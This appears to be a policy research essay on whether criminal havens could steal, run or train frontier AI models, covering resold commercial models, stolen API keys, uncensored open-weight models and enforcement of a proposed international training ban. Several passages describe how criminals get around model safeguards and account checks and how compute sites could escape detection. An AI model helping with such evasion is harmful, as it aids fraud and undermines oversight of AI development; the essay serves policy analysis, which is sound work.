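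The most likely thieves of frontier weights are the hacking services of large states, which have the best tools and the most to gain. They don't need a criminal haven, because their own governments already protect them. A criminal group would have a better chance if it paid an employee for help, or if a company had left a copy poorly protected. Experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

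A group that succeeded would probably try to make money from the weights quickly. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the hackers Fireworks blames for its October breaches resell stolen access to language models. The resellers need no chips of their own, because the victim pays for the computing. Such schemes have cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

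Selling weights would be harder. Banerjee's figure of $100 million is 4,000 times what the hackers wanted for Mistral's files, and very few buyers could pay it. A government that wanted the model badly enough might prefer to steal it directly. A buyer would also worry that the thieves had sold copies to others.

A ransomware gang might instead demand money from the developer for not publishing the weights. The developer could never be sure that the gang had deleted its copy, but victims of ordinary data theft have the same problem and some pay. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could afford a very large ransom, though its government would press it hard not to pay.

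The gang could keep a copy of the model even if it never ran it, because storage costs almost nothing. Running it would make sense only if the gang had work that free models could not do. Most fraud doesn't need a frontier model, but a gang that breaks into well-defended networks might pay for two servers and an engineer to run one.

Having the weights would change the gang's position with its host. Russia's security services would have uses for a frontier model, and a gang that gave them a copy might get better protection in return. A militia on the Thai border would have little use for the weights and would face intense foreign pressure for sheltering the gang that stole them, so it might well hand the gang over.

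## How criminals get AI now, and what a haven would add

A haven could easily house the few servers it takes to run a large model, but most criminals who use AI seem to manage without their own. They use commercial services, sometimes through accounts that other people pay for. Some download open-weight models altered to stop refusing requests. There is hardly any evidence that criminals train their own models from scratch.

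Nobody has measured how much criminals rely on each of these sources. AI companies can look for misuse on their own systems but can't see a gang running an open-weight model on its own computer, so their reports probably overstate the share of commercial services. Even so, criminals appear to use commercial services most, and altered open-weight models considerably less.

### Commercial models sold as criminal AI

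A website called Kriminal sells what it presents as an unrestricted AI built for criminals. Its operators denied on a crime network that they were reselling someone else's model, but *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, shows that they were. ThreatDown read the code that the site sends to visitors' browsers and found a list of suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators top up their credit.

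Kriminal relied mainly on Grok, xAI's model. It sent some requests to models from Mistral and Meta through OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to many models. It also offered Anthropic's Claude, though the code did not show how the operators got access to it. The site ran on Google Cloud. Subscriptions cost between $12.99 and $99 a month, and customers could pay in cryptocurrency without proving who they were.

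The business was probably tiny. On its home page, it claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, which is about eight per user. At the advertised price of ten cents each, those messages would have brought in about $1,800. Renting the two servers that could run a trillion-parameter model would cost $280,000 a year, so a business this small has to buy its answers from somebody else.

ThreatDown sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming its readers, but the list of suppliers comes from Kriminal's own code. ThreatDown thinks most products sold as criminal AI have no model of their own. Google found that a service called Xanthorox relied on commercial models despite claiming to be independent, according to TechAfrica News (2026). Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that fraudsters often use public models after getting around their safeguards,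 citing industry intelligence rather than Europol's own investigations.

More capable attackers also rent access to AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used software for pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another group tried a program that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Groups like these could presumably get a few servers of their own if they wanted them.

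The evidence about ordinary criminals is thinner. Google caught one group planning a mass attack through a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped the group find and exploit the flaw. It doubts that the model was Gemini but does not name another, so the group may have used a commercial service or a private copy. CyberInsider reports that Google later found that a financially motivated attacker had used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in less than six hours. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker in another case from Google's research worked through Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

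### Resold keys and free accounts

A program connects to a paid AI service with a key, which works much like a password. Anyone who steals the key can use the service at the owner's expense, and Fireworks blames its October breaches on hackers who resell this kind of access. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two sellers on criminal forums, one offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and the other access to several models. Both were new to the forums, so they may not have had anything to sell, but other members vouched for them.

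This trade doesn't depend on protected servers either. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the threat-intelligence company Open Measures, says that people who get around models' safeguards share techniques on 4chan and Discord, sell on Telegram and advertise on X.

Many AI companies also offer a limited amount of free use. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied software that passes the free use on a company's website or app to other programs, usually against the company's rules. They examined 100 projects by hand to learn what such software looks like, then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 5,181 candidates. They narrowed these to 510 with the help of an AI coding agent and checked each one by hand.

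They ended up with 513 projects that drew on 64 AI services. Just over half used at least one of four chatbots: DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and ChatGPT. Developers had created 93 per cent of the projects in 2026, including 253 from August to October. Growth may have been a little slower than this suggests, because the search could not find older projects that had already disappeared from GitHub. Most projects attracted little interest. The median project had one star, GitHub's version of a like, while the ten most popular had 89 per cent of all the stars.

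Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 58 banned at least one of the practices involved. Breaking a company's terms is often not a crime, and many of the users are probably programmers who don't want to pay. One project turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service chatbot into a free coding assistant. But some people do this for profit. Attackers opened thousands of accounts at Kilo Code, a coding service, to collect free credits, then resold the accounts or charged others to use them.

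The count leaves out paid subscriptions and keys like the ones Sophos saw for sale, so it is a poor measure of how much AI criminals use. But it is good evidence that criminals can get a commercial model without setting up servers in a militia's territory.

### Altered open-weight models

A criminal who worries about losing an account can download a model instead. The best study of these downloads, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), searches Hugging Face for "uncensored" models, meaning those without working safeguards.

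Hugging Face had more than 700,000 language models, far too many to install and test. Lin and colleagues gathered 17,104 candidates by searching for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known models. They then mapped which models were built from which others, and what text each was trained on. A model probably lacks safeguards if its parent lacks them or if it was trained on harmful text, even if its page doesn't mention this. They labelled 2,436 models from their descriptions, half of them uncensored, and trained a program to judge the rest from their descriptions and these connections. The program classed 11,598 as uncensored.

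To check the result, they put 55 harmful questions to 84 of these models and to 22 models with safeguards. The uncensored models answered 69 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the others.

There are far fewer than 11,598 distinct models. About three quarters are compressed copies, which people make to run models on cheaper hardware. Most descend from a few families. Of the 5,294 models whose files recorded their design, 2,820 used Meta's Llama design, 1,158 used Mistral's and 553 used one of Alibaba's Qwen designs.

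The download figures are a poor measure of crime. Twenty-five models had more than a million downloads each, and the average for all 11,598 was 15,461. The most popular, Mistral-7B, had nearly 20 million. It is an ordinary model that counts as uncensored because its developer released it without safeguards. The top ten account for nearly half of all downloads, and several of them are similar general-purpose models. One company's servers may also download the same file many times.

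Lin and colleagues also looked for services that run on these models. They found 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored chat, identified the models behind 65 of them and confirmed that 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Some of the 52 offered more than one service:

| Service | Websites |
|---|---|
| Sexual role-play | 37 |
| General uncensored chat | 15 |
| Help with hacking or malicious code | 10 |
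| Sexual storytelling | 8 |

The study treats the sexual services as malicious, although much of what they produce, but not all of it, would be legal in many countries. One site, Muah.AI, which had more than 14,000 active users, reportedly hosted role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse, some of which it has since removed. Two of the seven directories that the researchers searched list only sexual chatbots, so the sample leans toward sexual services. None of the four categories is fraud, the main business of the scam compounds, though the hacking services could help an extortion gang.

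Most of these sites don't need much equipment. The most popular model, MythoMax, powered 18 of the 52 sites. It has 13 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it would fit on a good gaming graphics card. About 70 per cent of the sites also offered commercial models or models with safeguards, so even a business built on uncensored models often rents some of its AI.

On three criminal forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty promoted services, and in the others experienced members explained how to set up a private copy. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since the research ended in July 2025, and more criminals may now find them good enough.

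### Models that criminals train themselves

Training a model from scratch is very rare. In Lin and colleagues' collection, 562 models came with an account of how their makers had modified them. In 523 cases the makers had trained only a small set of weights, and in 27 they had fine-tuned all of them. Lin and colleagues classed only 12 as training, and nothing suggests that any of these was near the frontier or that a criminal made it. They attribute the rarity of training to the money and time it takes.

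Even well-known criminal AI products tend to use models that someone else built. WormGPT, an early chatbot for criminals, was advertised as running on GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters. An earlier study that Lin and colleagues cite looked at 212 malicious AI services and identified only eight models behind them. Europol notes that criminals can tailor an existing model with malware samples or fraud guides.

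### Why a haven adds little today

This complicates the claim that havens are better suited to running models than to training them. A haven has enough electricity and space for a few servers, but so does almost any town. A fraudster in a scam compound can already send requests to a model in an ordinary data centre, where the power is reliable and somebody else repairs the machines. The haven protects the fraudster from arrest, as it did before AI, but it doesn't have to protect the computers that run the model.

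People who share altered models don't need a protected host either. Hugging Face mostly acts on complaints, and had flagged only 17 per cent of the uncensored models as breaking its content rules. A third of them were also available on other sites, including ModelScope, a Chinese platform, so removing a model from one site would do little to stop its spread.

The weakness of renting is that the supplier can cut the customer off. Google disabled the accounts behind PROMPTSPY, phone malware that used Gemini to decide what to tap on the victim's screen. But ThreatDown thinks services like Kriminal are hard to shut down, because each supplier sees only its own part of the business and there is no single host to raid. An operator who loses one account can open another or switch suppliers.

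A private copy avoids this problem, but a gang can keep one outside a haven, in a rented office or on a server leased under a false name. Moving the copy to a haven would help only if police or hosting companies were likely to find it in its current location.

### How restrictions could change the choice

Criminals can get AI easily partly because the law lets companies publish strong models and sell access to almost anyone. Governments could stop the release of new open-weight models above a certain ability, make AI companies verify their customers, and require data centres to check what their tenants are running. If they did, a gang with a leaked or stolen model would have trouble renting a server to run it, and premises that inspectors couldn't enter would become more useful.

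Europol reports that some fraud networks have already stopped using commercial bulletproof hosting and now run their own equipment, partly to avoid customer checks and partly to keep evidence from the police. Europol is describing general fraud infrastructure, not AI servers, but a gang that buys its own web servers to avoid checks might buy its own AI accelerators for the same reason.

Applying the earlier formula to the same pair of servers gives a rough idea of what protection would be worth. The calculation again assumes that an operator who has to leave recovers half of the servers' cost, and the yearly risks are invented.

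| Where the servers are | Yearly risk of losing the site | Income needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary country today | 0.1 | $84,000 |
| Haven | 0.5 | $200,000 |
| Ordinary country with strict customer checks | 1 | $350,000 |
| Ordinary country where police also search for such servers | 2 | $665,000 |

On these figures, a haven costs $116,000 a year more than operating elsewhere today. If other countries had strict customer checks, the haven would be $150,000 a year cheaper, and cheaper still if the police kept any servers they seized. The host could charge the operator up to the amount saved for protection. That is less than one month's rent on the three leased buildings at Royal Hill, so a host would have little reason to defend one pair of AI servers against serious foreign pressure. If that pressure also raised the risk in the haven to 1, the haven would lose its advantage over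 a country with customer checks.

Even criminals who need their own hardware don't always put it in a haven. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians over a network of at least 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, which fraudsters used to send messages and open fake accounts. Europol says gangs outside Europe often operate such equipment inside the EU by remote control. Keeping SIM cards near the victims makes the calls look local. AI servers can be anywhere with a decent internet connection, so they would be easier to move to a haven than SIM equipment, and arrests like these might persuade an operator to move them.

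Two servers would fit in a back room in any city, so even a strict government would miss some setups of that size. A site with several hundred accelerators is harder to hide and would gain more from a friendly host. Criminals could also keep using models they had already downloaded, wherever they were. A haven would therefore be most valuable for running models stronger than any that are free to download, and criminals would first have to steal those models.

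### Looking for AI servers in raids

AI accelerators in a raided scam compound would be the most direct evidence of such a shift. Investigators would need to record the type of each chip, because in a simple count of "computers" they could miss two servers worth more than everything else in the building. They would also need to copy the disks before anyone wiped or sold the machines, to find out which model the gang was running and whether the gang could have rented a similar one. A few gaming cards would be weak evidence, since scammers also use them to change their faces on video calls.

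A gang could keep its servers across town from its compound or in another haven, so finding none in the compound would not settle the question. Researchers could repeat Lin and colleagues' survey every year and try to trace where the computing takes place. Customs officers could watch for smuggled accelerators bound for Myanmar or Cambodia.

Prices might show a change in how criminals get AI sooner than police raids would. Kriminal's cheapest plan costs $12.99 a month, which suggests that its suppliers' safeguards and account checks add little to the cost of criminal AI. If criminals began paying hundreds of dollars for the same access, and bulletproof hosts began advertising accelerators, those safeguards and checks would probably be working, and servers in a haven would start to look like a reasonable investment.

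## What this means for an agreement that bans frontier training

Whether anyone could break a training ban from a criminal haven depends mostly on how large a training run the ban allows. Researchers have proposed limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. A run just over the lowest limit would need about 37 servers, which would fit in one lorry, while a run just over the highest would need twice the computing used to train Grok 4.

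### Four proposed limits

Of the four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the one by Scher and colleagues has the lowest limit, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The comparison lists 10²⁵ for Al Ramiah and colleagues, who give that number only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. It lists 10²⁷ for both *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

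The table converts each limit into a 100-day run, using the same assumptions as the Grok 4 estimate: H100s at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 1.3 kilowatts per chip and $2 per chip-hour.

| Proposal | Strict limit (FLOP) | H100s needed | Average power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 300 | 0.4 MW | $1.4 million |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (example) | 10²⁵ | 3,000 | 4 MW | $14 million |
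| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 380 MW | $1.4 billion |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 380 MW | $1.4 billion |

A scam compound could power the smallest of these runs. The run would need 2 per cent of the electricity that Thailand used to sell across the Myanmar border, or one tanker of diesel every 13 days. At the same cost per chip as a Grok 4-sized site, the installation would cost about $16 million. The Gatekeeper smugglers ordered more than 20 times as many chips as it would require.

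No criminal compound could power the largest training site, which would be slightly bigger than Colossus 1 and cost around $16 billion. It would use 19 times as much electricity as the supply from Thailand provided, and running it on diesel generators would use a tanker truck of fuel every 19 minutes.

A limit of 10²⁵ operations would be harder to enforce. A 4-megawatt site with 3,000 chips would cost roughly $160 million. Most criminal groups couldn't afford that, but a rich one with a patient host might. Renting chips would be far easier. If the four Chinese engineers in Malaysia had 2,400 H100s, they could have passed 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days and reached 10²⁵ in about four months.

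### What a low limit gains

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model. Developers can test a model's abilities only after training it, so a treaty limit must be based on something inspectors can measure beforehand. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. The limit is below what developers used to train DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴), which leaves some room for training methods to improve before a treaty takes effect.

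A gang that broke this limit in a haven would gain little at first. With today's better methods, its 300 chips might produce a model similar to the open-weight models of 2025, which it could download for free. A low limit is much easier to break, but it doesn't make the haven any more capable.

A limit of 10²⁷ operations is almost impossible to break from a haven, but it would also have allowed every training run documented so far. Companies could keep building better models, which criminals could then steal or download. The two proposals with this limit partly make up for it by requiring licences for runs above 10²⁵. Koopmanschap and Barten also list a speed limit of 10¹⁹ operations per second for Miotti's proposal, equal to about 10,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. If that applied to a whole training cluster, reaching 10²⁷ would take nearly eight years, so the proposal would be stricter than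 its limit on total operations suggests.

*Taking control* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote, recommended a much lower global cap of 10²⁴, described as around the size of ChatGPT. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that size, so governments would now find such a cap harder to accept. According to a comment under MIRI's explanation of its thresholds, the EU's AI Act starts its stricter duties at 10²⁵ and California's law on frontier models at 10²⁶. Neither law bans anything at those sizes.

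### The sixteen-chip rule

Scher and colleagues add a second limit that matters more for havens. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, in one place or linked together, would have to keep them at a declared site that inspectors monitor. Equivalence is based on memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an owner below the limit could hardly finish a forbidden run soon enough for it to be useful.

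A gang could also run one copy of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example without breaking the rule, since that takes exactly 16 H100s. It would break the rule with a single server of eight Nvidia B300s, which has more memory than 16 H100s. Every contributor to the Covenant-72B run would break it too, because each needed at least eight B200s. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an even lower limit of about eight unmonitored H100s in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals*, an answer on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

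Inspectors would struggle to enforce any rule of this kind on people who ignore it. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university lab. Unlike a university, a gang in a haven would not register its cluster.

### What outsiders could detect

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a site can be before outsiders are likely to miss it. If nobody is deliberately hiding the site, they think outsiders could mostly detect facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that. If somebody is hiding it, they can't rule out an undiscovered site of between 10,000 and 100,000, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues had given rough estimates of their own:

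| H100-equivalents | Koopmanschap and Barten, without concealment | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Detectable | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | Much harder | Unclear |
| 100 | Little to see from outside | Possibly quite difficult below this size |

The first kind of evidence is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In America, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A small building with several towers therefore stands out. Sites with 1,000 chips tend to use the same kind of chillers as many commercial buildings.

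Electricity use also makes large data centres easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Investigators could check the first group site by site, but the second is very large, and many businesses that aren't data centres also draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

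The 10-megawatt boundary comes largely from one program, written by Joshua Clymer, that picks out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample for setting a boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those published. They also consider their treatment of deliberate concealment incomplete.

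Epoch AI shows how much AI computing capacity a small research group can find with satellite images, permits and news reports. By 3 December 2026 its database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's total, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent, compared with the 15 per cent that Koopmanschap and Barten had to work with. The group still has trouble with sites under 100 megawatts, and some large sites lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

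Investigators would have fewer methods available in a haven. They could use satellites without anyone's permission, but they would need access to the airspace to fly aircraft and the power company's cooperation to use electricity records. However, a militia's territory has very few large industrial buildings, so a new one with rows of chillers would attract attention. A training run at the 10²⁷ limit would be very hard to miss. Satellites would probably not find a training run on 300 chips, so governments would have to rely on informants and chip purchase records.

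Once a site is found, someone still has to shut it down. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but leave open what should follow. Governments have known for years where the big scam compounds on the Myanmar border are, and many of those compounds still operate. Governments would presumably act faster against a frontier training run. They would also have more to seize, because the owner could not quickly replace $16 billion of equipment. An owner with 37 servers, however, could move them almost as easily as a scam gang moves its laptops.

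### Territories outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues propose that members normally refuse AI chips to any country outside the agreement. Members could buy chips fairly freely, as long as inspectors could track them to a declared site. People in non-member countries could still rent computing from data centres in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use, though members could decide to ban that too.

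Members would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, other members' reasonable measures to enforce the training ban on outsiders, but they would not have to take such measures themselves. The measures MIRI lists begin with trade restrictions and visa bans. Members could use targeted cyber or military action against a site only in an emergency or after everything else had failed.

Criminal havens don't fit neatly into this division between members and non-members. Karen State is part of Myanmar, so if Myanmar signed, its government would be promising to prevent training in places where its police can't go. Cambodia's government controls its territory, but survivors' testimony suggests that police there warned scam compounds about raids. MIRI describes inspections at 24 hours' notice, and an official who wanted to protect a training site could warn it in that time.

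The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitored sites to be open to physical inspection, and they suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each one within 12 hours from an international airport. Hardly any militia-held territory would meet that standard. A cluster above the 16-chip limit in a place that didn't meet it would automatically violate the treaty, so members would not have to prove what its owner was training. A treaty could go further and bar chips from particular districts as well as whole countries.

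The agreement would deny non-members new chips, and MIRI points out that their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. This is reassuring about a training run that needs 290,000 chips, but much less so about one that needs 300, because if customs officers caught 95 per cent of a 7,000-chip shipment, the 350 they missed would still be enough.

Non-members with few chips could still undermine the agreement through research. MIRI worries that companies in member countries might quietly move their research abroad, and that researchers there might find ways to train models with less computing power. It thinks a country short of chips would need many years of such research to cancel out the members' advantage. Under its proposal, members would ban their citizens from helping with forbidden research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. The risk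 of arrest would matter less to someone who already lived under a militia's protection and never planned to leave.

### Matching controls to activities

A ban on large training runs is a poor way to stop criminals from using models that other people have trained. The table pairs each activity with the control most likely to affect it.

| Activity | Most relevant control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
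| Training a frontier model | Tracking chips from factory to monitored site | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Stealing weights | Security at developers and data centres | A single theft can be enough |
| Downloading open weights | Decisions about what to publish | Models already published |
| Renting computing to run a model | Customer checks | Small customers and resold accounts |
| Running a model on private chips | Limits on unmonitored clusters | Anything up to two H100 servers |

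For training, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. A developer might spread a run across many buildings, but it would still need the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Each year of untracked sales makes that search harder.

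The risk of theft depends on how well developers guard their weights, and a treaty could increase it slightly. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the international inspectorate could ask for copies of models during monitored training runs, including the finished version. The draft calls for robust security and forbids inspectors to remove storage devices from a training site, but each copy the inspectorate held would give thieves another target. The danger would be modest while the ban held, because these models would all be trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

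Customer checks matter most for criminals who rent computing power. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, wants every data centre above 10¹⁷ operations per second to have a licence, track its hardware and verify its customers. That threshold is only about 100 H100s at 16-bit speed, so the rule would cover nearly every serious hosting company, but not a gang with two servers of its own.

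Rules on fine-tuning would do little to hinder criminals. Scher and colleagues would ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations and monitor it above 10²², to stop developers from making old models much more capable. Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, far below either limit. Training it on 4 billion tokens, enough to copy much of another model's reasoning skill, takes 2.4 × 10²², which would be legal with approval.

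### Why nobody can recall a copied model

Inspectors can count chips, lock them up and destroy them, but model weights are harder to control. MIRI notes that software in general is much harder to regulate than nuclear weapons. Anyone with a copy of the weights can make an identical one for the price of a disk. Even if police delete every copy they find, they can't tell whether others exist, and anyone who kept one can start sharing it again.

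Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using models that developers have already published, though they could prevent large modifications. This is one of their reasons for wanting an early ban. If a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, limits on training would come too late, and governments would also have to control inference, which would be far more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart explain that controlling inference would mean knowing about and monitoring every running copy. The approach they find promising is to stop the weights from ever leaving a closely watched data centre.

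Al Ramiah and colleagues describe model locking, a safeguard in which special chips would encrypt the weights during training. Only approved chips with the right key could run the finished model, so a thief couldn't use a stolen copy of the encrypted file. An outside body would hold the keys and could decide whether the developer may release the model. Model locking would take an estimated one to five years to develop. It would not stop the developer from misusing its own model, or protect a model whose unencrypted weights someone has already copied.

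A haven's importance depends partly on when a ban begins. If the ban begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model, a criminal group needs a huge site to train one. If such a model has already leaked, the group may need only two servers to run it, and limits on training won't prevent that.

### Whether to concentrate on large or small actors

Several researchers would start with large states and companies. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) deliberately consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They warn that checks on AI work can expose secrets, hold back useful research and concentrate power, and a narrow scope limits that harm. Scher and Thiergart also consider rich, sophisticated states the main threat. The example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendix B* begins with the American government asking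 companies with ties to the United States to stop training above 10²⁷ FLOP, then turns to other countries that host AI development.

This order makes sense while training takes a lot of computing power. The large companies have most of the chips, and they create most of the weights that criminals might steal and most of the methods that make training cheaper. A commenter on MIRI's post thinks it is possible to build superintelligence with 27 hours on a single H100. If so, the commenter argues, no government could realistically enforce a ban on it, so a sensible plan can't rely on one.

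Others fear that small territories will become decisive. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, more people can afford it and the sites become harder to find. If that requirement falls threefold each year, it will take a little over six years to fall a thousandfold, which is the difference between the highest and lowest limits. By early 2033, a gang with 300 chips could train a model as good as one that needs 290,000 today. A limit that stayed at 10²⁷ would permit that run. A limit of 10²⁴ would forbid it, but would not give inspectors a good way to find it.

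Scher and colleagues would try to slow this fall by restricting research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so monitoring them is conceivable, though it would seriously restrict scientific freedom. Most of these people work for large companies or universities in a few countries. Much of the early work would therefore be in America and China, even for those who worry most about small actors.

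The two sides disagree more about what to do with small clusters. Monitoring every group of 17 chips would burden universities and start-ups now, mainly to prevent a danger that may be years away. But a government that waits may lose track of the chips. Recording each sale of advanced chips would be a cheaper first step than inspecting every small owner, and it would preserve the information inspectors would need if they later had to lower the limit. They might not have long to use it, because if the number of chips needed for a given training run fell threefold each year, a run that needed 10,000 H100s, about as many as the smallest site satellites can reliably find, would need only about 1,000 two years later.
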